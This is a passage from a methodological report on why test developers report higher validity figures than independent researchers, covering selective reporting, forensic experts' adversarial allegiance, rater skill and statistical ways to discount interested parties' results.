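The table compares these results with those for integrity tests and violence risk tools. The AUCs for the PHQ-9 and the violence risk tools are approximate conversions from diagnostic odds ratios. The PHQ-9's fourfold gap in odds ratios looks smaller on this scale, but it is still the largest in the pooled comparisons that use AUCs. The gap for its total score is about as large as the drop in medical models' performance on new data, whoever tests them.

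| Instrument | Developers' figure against others' | Developer studies | Were differences in method controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity tests, predicting job performance | Corrected r .27 against .12 | About half of 104 studies, across all criteria | No |
| Nine violence risk tools | AUC about .76 against .67; two other reviews found little or no gap | 10 (12 samples) | Partly: type of offence, ethnicity and age |
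| PHQ-9, algorithm | AUC about .95 against .85 | 7, including close associates | Partly: translation and type of interview, separately |
| PHQ-9, total of 10 or more | AUC about .94 against .90 | 5, including close associates | Partly: translation and type of interview, separately |
| New medical risk models | AUC fell by .04 with an original author, .05 without | At least 10 models | No |
| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | AUC .76 to .83 against .47 to .84 | Epic's own validation | No: definitions of sepsis and patients differed |
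| Epic sepsis model, version 2 | AUC .83 to .86 against .82 to .92 | Epic's own validation at 3 sites | No |

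## Why are the developers' figures higher?

The gap has two main kinds of explanation. One is that developers' figures are too high, because people who want a test to work make many small choices in its favour, usually in good faith. The other is that developers run better studies. They train their raters, follow the manual and choose suitable people to test, so their figures correctly show how well the test can work when used properly.

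We can't tell which explanation applies from a researcher's motives alone. Lilienfeld and Jones point out that developers who badly want good results may work harder to keep their raters consistent, which would make the results more accurate as well as higher. Both explanations could be true of the same study.

### Reporting the best results

Suppose a test has a true validity of .15 and a researcher tries it on 100 workers. The correlation in any one study will miss .15 by luck, with a standard error of about .098. Now suppose the researcher records five unrelated outcomes, and the test predicts each of them equally well. The highest of five random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of the five correlations will average:

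.15 + 1.16 × .098 ≈ .26

A researcher who reports only that outcome has not made up any data, but the figure is about three-quarters too high. The exaggeration is smaller when the outcomes are correlated, as they usually are. For example, workers who are often late also tend to be absent.

Leaving out whole studies can have the same effect. With 100 people, a correlation has to reach about .197 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true validity is .15, about 32% of studies will reach that threshold by chance. If only those studies are published, the average published correlation will be .26.

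The table gives the average reported correlation under several rules, for a test whose true validity is .15:

| What researchers report | 100 people per study | 400 people per study |
|---|---|---|
| Every result | .15 | .15 |
| Best of five unrelated outcomes | .26 | .21 |
| Best of five outcomes whose chance errors correlate at .5 | .23 | .19 |
| Best of five analyses of one outcome, with errors correlated at .9 | .19 | .17 |
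| Only significant positive results | .26 | .16 |

Larger samples nearly eliminate the problem of unpublished failures, because about 86% of studies with 400 people are significant and few go unpublished. They help much less when researchers choose which outcome to report, since the best of five is still .06 too high at that sample size.

Lilienfeld and Jones suspect that this choice among outcomes is an important cause of allegiance effects. They note that it has received less attention than unpublished studies, perhaps because it is harder to detect. Nobody had measured how common it was in validation research, so they relied on evidence from medicine. In 2005, Chan and Altman found that reports of medical trials left out about 20% of the outcomes, and that the missing outcomes were about twice as likely to be non-significant as significant. Among trial authors who insisted that they had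 reported everything, 32% had named at least one outcome in their methods section that was missing from the results.

For psychological tests, Lilienfeld and Jones could offer only an anecdote. While reviewing research on the Rorschach inkblot test, Lilienfeld and his co-authors found that a researcher had reported several negative findings in a dissertation but apparently left them out of the published article. Lilienfeld was a prominent critic of the Rorschach, so he had a motive to look for such omissions. He and Jones also acknowledge that omitting an outcome can be reasonable, for example when the researcher measured it badly or the journal was short of space.

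Leaving out non-significant results can't explain the gap for most violence risk tools. It raises the average most when a test's true validity is low and the studies are small, which may be the case for integrity tests. The samples in the 2013 meta-analysis of violence risk tools by Singh and colleagues averaged 290 people. If a tool's true correlation with reoffending is .28, as Blair and colleagues found in independent studies, nearly every study of that size will be significant, and leaving out the rest would raise the average by less than .001. To get from .28 to the .37 in developers' own studies, developers would have to leave out results that were significant but disappointing. Choosing the best of five unrelated outcomes would raise the figure to about .34.

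Lilienfeld and Jones add that missing studies should produce an allegiance effect only if developers are less willing than outsiders to submit negative results. If journals reject negative results no matter who submits them, developers' and outsiders' averages rise together.

Outsiders can also report selectively, since some may hope to show that a popular test fails. If such researchers report the worst of five unrelated outcomes, the reported validity will average about .04 for a test with a true validity of .15. The true value could therefore lie between the developers' figures and the outsiders', so the gap between them does not measure how much the developers exaggerate.

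### Other ways to raise a figure

Even worthless questions can look good in the sample used to choose them. Suppose a developer writes 100 questions that have nothing to do with theft, tries them on 200 workers and keeps the ten that correlate most strongly with theft, scoring each in whichever direction fits. The ten-question scale will correlate at about .4 with theft among those 200 workers and at zero among anyone else. Any later paper that uses the same 200 workers will repeat the error. This can't fully explain the gap that Blair and colleagues found for the three risk tools, because the gap remained when they removed the initial validation studies.

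Researchers also have to decide how to analyse their data, including whether to exclude outliers or people who seem to have answered carelessly, how to fill in missing data, and whether to report men and women separately. Lilienfeld and Jones call the favourable use of such choices "data massaging", though they think researchers may make most or all of them in good faith. Picking the best analysis raises the reported validity less than picking the best outcome, because different analyses of the same outcome usually give similar results. But the two effects add up, so a researcher who picks the best of five analyses of the best of five outcomes will report about .30 on average, twice the true validity.

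Readers have more trouble discounting the effect when researchers search the data for significant results and then present them as predictions. Lilienfeld and Jones accept searching as long as researchers disclose it.

They also describe selective checking. Researchers whose results look bad will check the raw data for mistakes, such as forgetting to reverse the scoring of two questions, but those whose results look good have little reason to. Errors that lower the correlation are therefore fixed more often than errors that raise it. The effect is probably small unless errors are common or large. If one study in five contained an error of .10, equally often in either direction, and researchers caught every error that lowered the correlation and none that raised it, the average correlation would be too high by only .01.

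The choice of criterion can matter more than any of these, as the difference between self-reports and employers' records showed for integrity tests. A developer who decides at the start to use self-reports can get higher figures without hiding an outcome or dropping a study, so a reader who checked the data would find nothing missing.

### Experts who think one side has hired them

The explanations so far concern what researchers do with the scores, but the scoring itself can also be biased. In American courts, psychologists hired by opposing sides often disagree about how dangerous the same person is, and their scores tend to favour the side that hired them, a pattern called adversarial allegiance. *When experts disagreed, who was correct?* (Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2012) says that in hearings on the detention of sex offenders, state experts had reported much higher scores on the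 PCL-R, the psychopathy checklist, than defence experts. But lawyers choose their experts, so the pattern might show only that each side finds people who already agree with it.

To separate influence from selection, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, deceived 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the procedure. The team offered experts free training on the PCL-R and the Static-99 in return for scoring case files later at $100 a file. When the experts came back three weeks later, a retired lawyer told half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. He talked to each expert for 15 minutes about the case from that side's point of view. All the experts then scored the same files from real past cases.

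On the three main cases, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The scale runs to 40, and 30 is the usual threshold for concern. The largest difference that Murrie and colleagues report was 0.85 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give the offender a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert would about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference between the two groups.

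The team also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert. In 29% of pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs. The difference between two scores varies more than either score does, so if six points is twice the standard error of a single score, the right figure may be nearer 8%, which is still far below 29%.

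Differences on the Static-99 were smaller. Static-99 raters mostly record facts such as age and previous convictions, whereas PCL-R raters have to decide whether someone is superficially charming. A blog post, *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), reports that the difference on the revised version, the Static-99R, was statistically significant in only one of four cases.

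The experts don't seem to have cheated. Murrie told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, that most people in the field try to be objective, and that not every expert in the study gave biased scores. When the team later asked experts who was most vulnerable to bias, public employees named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced experts. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests that being hired makes experts feel part of a team, and that they then give more weight to evidence that fits their side. A test's developer could be biased in the same way without realizing it.

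The experiment shows that scores can drift, but not that developers' validity figures are too high. If a rater adds three points to everyone's score, the ranking stays the same, and so do the correlation and the AUC. Drift raises validity only if the rater gives extra points to the people who go on to offend, which requires knowing or guessing who they are.

In a retrospective study, raters score old files after the outcome has happened, so they may know who reoffended. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 8 points within each group and that an unbiased rater would get an AUC of .67. A rater who knew who had reoffended and gave those people three extra points would get an AUC of .76. In the 2013 meta-analysis, the figures were about .67 for other researchers and .76 for tool authors, so a drift as large as the one Murrie and colleagues produced could explain the whole gap.

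Nobody has shown that knowing the outcome influenced raters' scores. It can't if they score people before the outcome is known, or if someone removes the outcome from old files before they rate them. Blair and colleagues found no difference in validity between prospective and retrospective studies, which is evidence against this bias for the three tools they studied. When a computer scores a questionnaire, a similar bias is possible only if the criterion depends on someone's judgement. For example, an interviewer who has seen a patient's PHQ-9 score may be influenced by it when deciding whether the patient is depressed.

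Fixed scoring rules don't remove all discretion. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey by Chevalier and colleagues of 109 experts who evaluate sex offenders for possible detention. The Static-99R's developers offer several comparison groups for turning a score into a reoffending rate, and tell evaluators to use their judgement in choosing one. Defence evaluators more often favoured comparing the person with ordinary offenders and reporting five-year rates and confidence intervals, while prosecution evaluators more often favoured the high-risk comparison group and ten-year rates. The same score can therefore give quite different impressions of the same man. Even when a test is scored automatically, its developer has similar freedom to choose the sample, the follow-up period and the cut-off reported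 in the abstract.

The survey didn't assign evaluators to sides at random, so their own choice of side could explain some of the pattern. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) found that some experts do choose sides. Neal asked 206 forensic psychologists whose requests they would accept in death penalty cases. Eighteen would work only for the defence, or only for the defence and the court, and none would work only for the prosecution. On average, those eighteen opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 140 who would work for anyone.

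Selection could affect validation research too. A researcher who gets good early results with a test may keep teaching it and writing about it, while one who gets poor results may drop it. Reviewers who later rated these researchers' beliefs would find that believers reported higher validity, even though the results came before the belief. This could explain a gap between enthusiasts and sceptics. It explains a gap between developers and outsiders less well, because developers were committed to their test before anyone had validated it. Still, developers who get poor results are more likely to abandon a test before outsiders hear of it.

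### The case for better studies

The developers of the Level of Service tools, which include the LSI-R, make the most detailed argument that developers run better studies. Prison and probation staff use these tools to judge an offender's risk of any new offence and decide how much supervision and treatment to provide. Assessors rate factors such as criminal history, antisocial attitudes, companions, work and substance abuse, so the score depends on how well they gather information.

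In *Sources of Variability in Estimates of Predictive Validity*, Andrews, Bonta and colleagues (2011) tried to explain why studies of these tools disagreed so much. They found higher validity in studies with longer follow-up and in studies by researchers with an allegiance to the tools. When they considered both factors together, mean correlations with reoffending rose from the .20s, through the mid .30s, to the .40s, among both men and women.

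These researchers had a financial stake in the explanation, because Bonta, their colleague Wormith and Andrews's estate receive royalties on the tools, as the paper's opening note states. Andrews and colleagues accepted the gap, which Harris, Rice and Quinsey had denied for their own two tools, and argued that it reflected careful use. They reasoned that researchers with an allegiance to a tool make sure that agencies support it, that staff score it properly and that the records of new offences are accurate. They compared this to the treatment of offenders, where "demonstration projects" differ from agencies' routine programmes.

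This explanation is arithmetically plausible, because unreliable scoring lowers a correlation by the same formula as an unreliable criterion. If a tool's correlation is .37 when raters agree at .90, it will fall to about .28 when they agree at .52. Poor scoring could therefore produce the whole gap that Blair and colleagues found, but only if agreement were very low. Such low agreement seems unlikely for a tool such as the Static-99, whose items are mostly factual, and more likely for one that requires a long interview.

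Incomplete records have a similar effect. Suppose that half of a group reoffend and the tool's AUC is .76. If the police record only 60% of the people who reoffend, then two in every seven people whom researchers count as law-abiding have in fact reoffended. When researchers compare a recorded offender with one of these hidden offenders, the tool does no better than a coin toss, so the measured AUC is:

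5/7 × .76 + 2/7 × .50 ≈ .69

A short follow-up also lowers the measured validity, because it counts people who offend after it ends as non-offenders. This fits Andrews and colleagues' finding of higher validity in longer studies. A researcher who waits longer or gets better records measures the tool's validity more accurately.

It is harder to say whether one choice of people to study is better than another. A group with more varied scores will produce a higher correlation. If the standard deviation were a third larger, for example, a correlation of .28 would rise to about .36. A developer might choose such a group because it matches the population the tool is for, or because it makes the tool look good. Users need to know whether the group resembles the people they will assess.

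When Andrews and colleagues controlled for whether each study was Canadian, neither allegiance nor length of follow-up remained significant. Canadian studies had higher validity, and the tools' developers worked in Canada. If most of the allegiant studies were also Canadian, a regression can't reliably separate the two effects, so the loss of significance doesn't show that allegiance had no effect.

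Andrews and colleagues suggested that staff in Canada might have used the tools more carefully, that the records of reoffending might have been more accurate, or that the tools might not transfer fully to other countries. The first two would support the view that the developers' studies were better. The third would mean that the developers' figures were accurate for Canada but too high for other countries. All three seem reasonable, but it seems just as reasonable that researchers close to the developers were more selective in what they reported. The published averages fit all four explanations equally well.

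Olver, Stockdale and Wormith found a similar difference between countries in a much larger meta-analysis in 2014, with higher validity in Canadian samples. This strengthens the evidence for the difference but doesn't identify its cause. The meta-analysis also wasn't independent, since Wormith co-authored the tools.

### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations lead to different expectations in three situations:

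| Situation | If selective analysis and reporting cause the gap | If better studies cause it |
|---|---|---|
| A computer scores the test | The gap stays | Any part due to skilled raters disappears |
| Researchers register their outcomes in advance and report all of them | The gap shrinks | The gap stays |
| Developers train an independent team | The gap stays | The gap shrinks |

Biased scoring is an exception in the first row, because it inflates the figures but a computer would prevent it.

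A fair amount of evidence counts against rater skill as a general explanation. Integrity tests, the PHQ-9 and the first version of Epic's sepsis model need no skilled rater, yet developers or their associates generally reported higher figures for all three than outsiders did.

But a good study depends on more than its raters. Developers of an automatic test may still choose better criteria or more suitable participants. For example, the allegiant PHQ-9 teams more often used the preferred diagnostic interview, although a gap remained when Manea and colleagues accounted for this.

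The most direct way to test whether selective publication explains the developers' higher figures would be to compare registered with unregistered studies, but the main reviews of allegiance effects in testing didn't do this. Lilienfeld and Jones cite some evidence from medicine that studies found through public registries report smaller effects than those found in ordinary databases. This suggests that selective publication raises the average effect, but not that developers publish more selectively than other researchers.

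Psychotherapy research offers a more useful clue. Luborsky and colleagues found that treatment effects were smaller when a study's first and second authors differed more in their allegiance. Such a team still includes someone who believes in the treatment and knows it from the inside, and that knowledge should still help, but it also includes someone with a reason to object to choices that favour the treatment. Lilienfeld and Jones caution that the finding has several possible interpretations. For instance, authors who disagree may choose to study harder comparisons.

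An ideal study would give independent teams the developers' training and access to the same records, have them assess similar people, and compare their results with the developers'. None of the reviews contained enough such studies to pool, and most of the studies that Singh and colleagues collected didn't report whether the raters had any training.

Translators offer a rough test of whether expertise produces the developers' higher figures, because they know the manual line by line. If it did, their results should have been close to the developers', but in the 2013 meta-analysis they were closer to everyone else's. The Level of Service findings suggest that the move to a new country could account for some of the gap between translators and developers.

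The second version of Epic's model is the best example on the other side, because outside researchers who followed Epic's advice got results at least roughly as good as Epic's own. But Epic had also changed the model, so the comparison doesn't show how much following the same advice would have improved the first version's results.

Training doesn't protect against bias. All the experts in the Murrie experiment had attended the same workshop on the same tools weeks earlier, and their scores still depended on who they thought had hired them.

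Skilled scoring therefore can't explain the gap for automatic tests, where the choice of outcomes, criteria and samples is a more likely reason. For tools that people score by hand, careful use could explain a good deal of the gap. We can't tell from the available studies how much each cause contributes, and the proportions probably vary by test.

### Which figure an ordinary user needs

Even if careful use explains the entire gap and every figure the developers published is correct, most users should expect the lower figure, because they will use the tool under ordinary conditions. A probation office with high staff turnover, short interviews and incomplete files is closer to a routine programme than to a demonstration project.

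The difference can be large. For the Level of Service tools, a correlation of .42 is an example of the highest figures and .25 of the lowest. If half of a group reoffends and an office treats the higher-scoring half as high risk, a correlation of .42 between being in that half and reoffending means that 71 of every 100 high-risk people reoffend. At .25, about 62 do. If the office plans its supervision around the first figure but the second is correct, about nine more of every 100 people under strict supervision than it expected would not have reoffended.

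Scoring can be much less consistent in real cases than in research. Palo Alto University's *What should forensic psychologists know about PCL-R training for field reliability challenges* reports that opposing evaluators in sex offender hearings agreed at only .39 on the PCL-R, where 1 is perfect agreement. If research raters agree at .90 and their scores on a tool correlate at .37 with reoffending, a drop in agreement to .39 would lower that correlation to about .24, assuming the disagreement is random. Contested hearings are an extreme case because each side chooses its own experts, and agreement should be higher among hospital staff who all work for the same employer. But the tool's manual will usually report the agreement between research raters.

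Relying on the lower figure can also do harm if it is wrong. A hospital that trains its staff, checks how well they agree and assesses the kind of patients the developers studied may do as well as the developers. If it rejects the tool because careless users got poor results, it may fall back on unaided judgement, which could be worse. So the developers' figure is a reasonable forecast for users who can show that they meet the developers' conditions.

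When a developer says that outsiders got poor results because they used the tool badly, others can check this claim only if both sides have recorded how they used it. Developers therefore need to report how long they trained the raters, how well the raters agreed, what information the raters had and how the researchers found out who reoffended. Reports often leave out these details, as many of those in the 2013 meta-analysis did.

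## How should a reader adjust a figure from an interested party?

A hospital or employer choosing a test often has only one validity figure, and it comes from the test's developer. The figure probably overstates how valid the test will be in ordinary use, but the study behind it is still useful. A reader can work out what the study measured, look for comparable independent results, and then subtract an allowance, with its own margin of error, for the developer's involvement.

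### What to record first

It's best to choose a discount before looking at the result, because a reader who already knows the correlation may pick a discount to suit it. In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) set out a method for combining flawed medical studies. They insist that the people who estimate a study's bias should ignore its observed effect.

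A reader can first look for ties between the researchers and the test by comparing the names on the study with those on the manual and its translations, checking the acknowledgements for money or help, and searching for earlier papers written with a developer. A missing declaration of interests is little evidence that no tie exists. The kind of tie also matters, because translators of violence risk tools got results closer to those of outsiders than to those of the tools' authors.

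A reader can next check whether the study used new people or the development sample. If the paper is vague, the recruitment site, dates and sample size often give the answer. A figure from the development sample needs more than the usual discount, because the amount of shrinkage depends on how many questions the developer tried and discarded. It's safer to set it aside and look for a later figure.

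A reader can check what outcome the test was validated against, who judged it and whether that person knew the test scores. Wood and colleagues compared medical trials that adequately concealed who had received the treatment with trials that didn't. According to the slides *Investigating and dealing with bias*, inadequate concealment made odds ratios about 25% more favourable to the treatment when the outcome was subjective, but made almost no difference when it was objective. A developer's study that relies on an interviewer's judgement therefore deserves more suspicion than one that relies on death records.

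Finally, a reader can compare the outcomes listed in the methods section with those in the results. If the researchers measured five and reported one, the reported figure may be the most favorable of the five.

### Comparing like with like

An observed correlation can't be compared with a corrected one. If a hiring test's manual reports a validity of .40 after correcting for unreliability in supervisors' ratings, and those ratings had a reliability of .52, the observed correlation was .40 × √.52, or about .29. Any study used for comparison should also have a similar criterion, similar people and a similar follow-up period.

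Turner and colleagues suggest writing down the target question first. For a hospital, this might be how well a tool will predict violence within two years when the hospital's nurses score its patients. The reader then imagines a perfect version of the published study. Internal bias is the difference between the real study and this perfect version, and external bias is the difference between the perfect version and the target question. Raters who knew which patients had reoffended would cause internal bias. Giving raters a week of special training would cause external bias, because even a flawless study with such raters wouldn't show how well the hospital's nurses would do.

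The hospital needs to allow for both, but a researcher who only wants to know how well the tool can work under the developer's conditions needs to allow just for internal bias.

### The calculation

Suppose the developer of a risk tool reports a correlation of .34 with reoffending among 200 people who were not in the development sample. A reader can estimate how much to lower that figure from the three tools that Blair and colleagues studied, where correlations averaged .37 in studies by the tools' authors and .28 in independent ones.

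The calculation uses Fisher's z, a rescaled correlation whose margin of error depends only on the number of people:

z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

1. Convert the developer's result. An r of .34 becomes a z of .354, with a standard error of 1/√197, or .071.
2. Subtract the average bias. On this scale .37 and .28 become .388 and .288, a gap of .10, so the adjusted z is .254.
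3. Add the uncertainty about the bias. If the bias varies between developer studies with a standard deviation of .10, the new standard error is √(.071² + .10²), or .123.
4. Calculate the 95% interval, .254 ± 1.96 × .123. It runs from about .01 to .49.

Converted back to a correlation, the adjusted estimate is .25, with an interval from .01 to .46, compared with .21 to .46 before the adjustment. The upper limit has hardly changed, so the developer may still be right, but the study no longer rules out a nearly useless tool.

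A reader can then add an independent study of 150 people with a correlation of .18, which is a z of .182. Each study's weight is one divided by its squared standard error, which is 147 for the independent study and 66 for the developer's, so the smaller study has more than twice the weight. The pooled z is .20, with an interval from .07 to .34.

The table shows how much this depends on the assumed standard deviation of the bias, with all results converted back to correlations:

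| Allowance for bias | Developer's study alone | Both studies pooled | Developer's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .34 (.21 to .46) | .27 (.17 to .37) | 57% |
| Exactly .10 | .25 (.11 to .37) | .22 (.12 to .32) | 57% |
| .10, standard deviation .05 | .25 (.08 to .40) | .21 (.10 to .32) | 47% |
| .10, standard deviation .10 | .25 (.01 to .46) | .20 (.07 to .33) | 31% |

The pooled estimate barely changes across the last three rows, and it doesn't depend heavily on the average bias either. With a standard deviation of .10 and an average bias of zero, the pooled correlation would be .23. An independent study therefore makes the result much less sensitive to guesses about the developer's bias.

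Studies of this size would produce correlations at least as far apart as .34 and .18 about one time in nine by chance alone, so the pair doesn't show that this developer's result was biased. The pooled interval also leaves out real differences between the places where people use the tool, and two studies are too few to estimate those differences.

### Choosing the allowance

Some evidence supports the average bias of .10. The averages of .37 and .28 had confidence intervals of .33 to .41 and .26 to .31, which gives the gap between them a standard error of about .03. But that standard error only covers uncertainty about the average, and the bias in any one developer's study may be much larger or smaller. Nobody has measured how much the bias varies between studies, so the standard deviation of .10 is a judgement. It implies that about one developer study in six has no upward bias and that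 another one in six is too high by more than .20.

The average of .37 may be too large for this example, because it included initial validation studies and Harris, Rice and Quinsey found no gap for two of the three tools. A reader should use a gap from the same kind of test where one exists. The same calculation works for diagnostic odds ratios after converting them to natural logarithms. The gap Singh and colleagues found between 6.22 and 3.08 then becomes about .70.

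A simpler approach is to multiply every developer's figure by .28/.37, or about .76. This turns a correlation of .34 into .26, almost the same result as subtraction. The two methods differ more at .15 (.11 by multiplication, .05 by subtraction) and at .60 (.45 and .53). Turner and colleagues allow for both kinds of bias, since some flaws add a fixed amount to a result and others change it in proportion. There is too little evidence on developers' studies to show which method fits better. With either one, an adjustment without its own margin of error makes the adjusted figure look as precise as the original.

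Uncertainty about bias also limits how much a developer can gain from a larger sample. If the bias has a standard deviation of .10, a developer study's weight cannot exceed 100, the weight of an independent study with 103 people. Repeating the study may not help much either. If ten developer studies of 200 people had unrelated biases, their pooled z would have a margin of error of about .08. If all ten shared the same bias, perhaps because the same team chose the criterion each time, the margin would be .20. Turner and colleagues note that biases probably are related across studies and that their own method, which doesn't account for this, doesn't reduce the weight of flawed studies enough.

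### Published methods

The calculation above is a simple version of the one Turner and colleagues used. They applied their version to eight studies of anti-D immunoglobulin, an injection that stops some pregnant women from developing antibodies that could harm a later baby. Only one of the studies was a randomised trial. Four assessors, who were the paper's authors, judged how far each flaw could have moved each result by marking a range they thought was twice as likely as not to contain the true bias. Such a range covers about one standard deviation either side of the average, so the allowance in the example corresponds to a range from 0 to .20.

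The adjustment moved the pooled odds ratio only from .28 to .25, slightly further from no effect, but nearly tripled its variance. The injection still looked effective. The checklist took at least three hours to complete for each study, and each assessor needed another two to prepare and give estimates. Few people buying a test will do this much work, so a single allowance taken from a meta-analysis is a reasonable shortcut.

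Turner and colleagues developed the method for treatments, but researchers have also used it for associations, which are closer to validity coefficients. For *Objectively Measured Physical Activity and Fat Mass in Children*, a group with quantitative training assessed internal bias and a group with subject knowledge assessed external bias.

Expert opinion is the weakest part of the method. In *Agreement was moderate between data-based and opinion-based assessments of biases*, researchers picked pairs of trials that a statistical model rated the most and least biased in a meta-analysis. Assessors who read summaries of the trials' designs judged the two equally biased in 68% of cases. Rhodes, Savović and colleagues (2019), in *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis*, therefore combined opinion with data from 64 earlier meta-analyses. The three ways they tried of combining them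 gave similar results in their two examples.

Villner and Bottai (2025), in *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis*, describe a model by Dias and colleagues that comes closest to the problem of developers' studies, because it can assume that bias favours the treatment the study's sponsor sells. Villner and Bottai also warn that if experts are wrong about a bias, the adjusted result will reflect their error.

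Other methods require less detailed judgements. Verde and Rosner's model treats each study as possibly biased and starts by assuming that about a third are. *Efficient Prior Sensitivity and Tipping-point Analysis for Medical Research* (2025) uses it to test how much the conclusions depend on that assumption. The method in Zou's *Bias-aware meta-analysis* (2026) needs only an upper limit on the bias and widens the confidence interval to allow for it. The same reasoning can show how much bias it would take to overturn a result. The developer's .34 would stay significantly above zero unless the bias could exceed about .24 on the z scale, more than twice the average gap. Like failsafe N, this tests only whether the tool predicts anything.

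### Testing for a gap in a meta-analysis

A meta-analyst with enough studies can measure the gap directly. The simplest way is a subgroup analysis, which pools the developer studies and the independent studies separately, then divides the difference between the two pooled estimates by its standard error. A result above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. For Blair and colleagues' three tools, the result was about 3.6.

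Meta-regression can also take account of other differences between the studies. A simple version is:

z = a + b × (1 for a developer study, 0 for an independent one) + c × (length of follow-up) + error

Here b is the gap between developer and independent studies with the same length of follow-up. Larger studies get more weight, but the weights level off if results vary for reasons the regression doesn't include.

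Neither method shows what caused the gap. Cuijpers, Griffin and Furukawa (2021), in *The lack of statistical power of subgroup analyses in meta-analyses*, note that nobody assigns studies to subgroups at random. When there are few studies, their features also tend to be correlated, as authorship and country were for the Level of Service tools.

A more basic problem is power, the chance of detecting a gap that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Suppose a meta-analysis has five developer studies and 45 independent ones, each with 200 people. The true gap is .10 on the z scale, and real differences between studies have a standard deviation of .10. The standard error of the gap is then:

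√(.015/5 + .015/45) ≈ .058

where .015 is the variance of one study's result (.005 from sampling and .01 from real differences). The power is only about 41%. Adding independent studies hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would raise it to only 45%. Making all 50 studies enormous would raise it to 56%. If 25 of the 50 were developer studies, it would be 82%.

Simulations in *Risk of bias* (Hempel, Miles and colleagues, 2013) show the same pattern for medical trials. In one scenario, with 50 trials of 50 people each, split evenly between high and low quality, the power to detect a modest effect of quality was about 45%. Having ten times as many people in each trial raised power only to 55%, while doubling the number of trials raised it to about 75%. When only a quarter of the trials were in the smaller group, power rarely reached 80% in any scenario.

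Cuijpers and colleagues calculated that a meta-analysis might need only six studies to detect a treatment effect of half a standard deviation, but more than 350 to detect a subgroup difference of 0.2 standard deviations (about .10 between correlations) if one subgroup held a tenth of the studies. In the 2013 meta-analysis of violence risk tools, the tools' authors supplied 12 of the 104 samples.

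Most reviews have far fewer studies than that. *Investigations of Heterogeneity in Diagnostic Test Accuracy Meta-Analysis* (2026) found that reviews of diagnostic tests typically included 12 studies and examined four study features, with about six studies in each subgroup. It also cites guidance that allows comparing categories with as few as four studies. With four developer studies among 50, the comparison in the example above would have a power of about 35%.

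A non-significant result from such a review is therefore weak evidence that developers' studies are no different. Significant results are unreliable too. With five developer studies, an estimated gap has to exceed .11 to be significant, so every significant estimate in the right direction would overstate the true gap of .10. Those estimates would average about .15. Checking many study features also makes false alarms more likely.

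*Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews* recommends that reviewers decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then calculate their power to detect it. They should not base this calculation on the observed difference. Publishing the estimated difference with its confidence interval would also show readers which differences the data can rule out.

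### Is it unfair to discount by author?

Discounting a study because of its author can look like an ad hominem argument, which rejects a claim because of who makes it. In medicine, the dispute was over whether the checklist that Cochrane's reviewers use to judge bias in a trial should include funding source. Sterne (2013), in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, noted that drug company trials tend to be the work of highly skilled and experienced professionals. By the same reasoning, if a test developer trained the raters well and reported every outcome, a reader shouldn't subtract .10 from the developer's figure because other developers were less careful.

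If a developer releases the data and all the outcomes, an outsider can check the analysis, and the author's name should matter much less. But most readers see only a number that depends on many choices, such as which criterion to use and which people to leave out. The average gap between developers' and independent results in similar studies can help them estimate the effect of those choices. A checklist of methods may not be enough, because in the drug research that Lexchin and colleagues reviewed, company funding was associated with favourable results but not with poorer methods.

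Developers' greater care may explain some of the gap, so discounting their figures isn't an accusation. But an average discount penalises careful developers. If the assumptions in the example are right, one in six developer studies has no upward bias, and the calculation lowers those figures anyway. The fairest remedy is to reduce the discount when there is evidence of care. Suppose the developer of the tool in the example had named every outcome in advance, reported them all, and had an outside team score the patients. A reader might then assume an average bias of .03 with a standard deviation of .05, which would put the correlation at .31, with an interval from .15 to .46. Those numbers are a judgement too, but the developer can dispute them by pointing to what the study did. A reader who has already lowered a figure for a particular flaw, such as a favourable criterion, should also use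 a smaller discount to avoid counting the flaw twice.

Independent studies need the same scrutiny. If the one in the example might be biased in either direction, and that bias has a standard deviation of .05, the pooled correlation is about .21 and its interval widens slightly, to between .06 and .34.

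## Which safeguards work?

A developer's figure can be discounted after publication, but researchers have also proposed safeguards to keep it from being too high in the first place. Most of the evidence on these safeguards comes from medicine, economics and general psychology, and the best experiment was about factory pollution, so it isn't always clear how far the results apply to tests.

### Disclosing interests

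A declaration of interests can help only readers who notice it and know what to do about it. It doesn't change how researchers choose outcomes or score people.

John, Loewenstein and colleagues ran a randomised trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* from 2014 to 2018, reported in *Effect of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review* (2019). In the trial, 838 peer reviewers assessed 1,480 manuscripts, and only some of them saw the authors' conflict-of-interest declarations. According to UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don’t Affect Peer Review* (2019), reviewers didn't take the declarations into account in their recommendations, probably because they had no clear guidance on how to use them. Loewenstein told Carnegie Mellon University that the medical and academic establishments wrongly think disclosure has dealt with conflicts of interest.

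Declarations also can't help readers tell one study from another if every study has one. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, reviewed 55 large heart trials supported by an American public funder, 25 of them published in 2000 or later. About three-quarters of those 25 had a disclosure section, and in every case at least one author had a consulting relationship with industry.

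Research on risk tools has the opposite problem, since none of the 25 studies by tools' authors or translators declared the connection. Readers in that field would learn something from a statement that the first author wrote the tool, especially if the journal added that such studies have reported correlations about .10 higher than independent ones. We don't know whether readers would act on it.

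### Registering outcomes in advance

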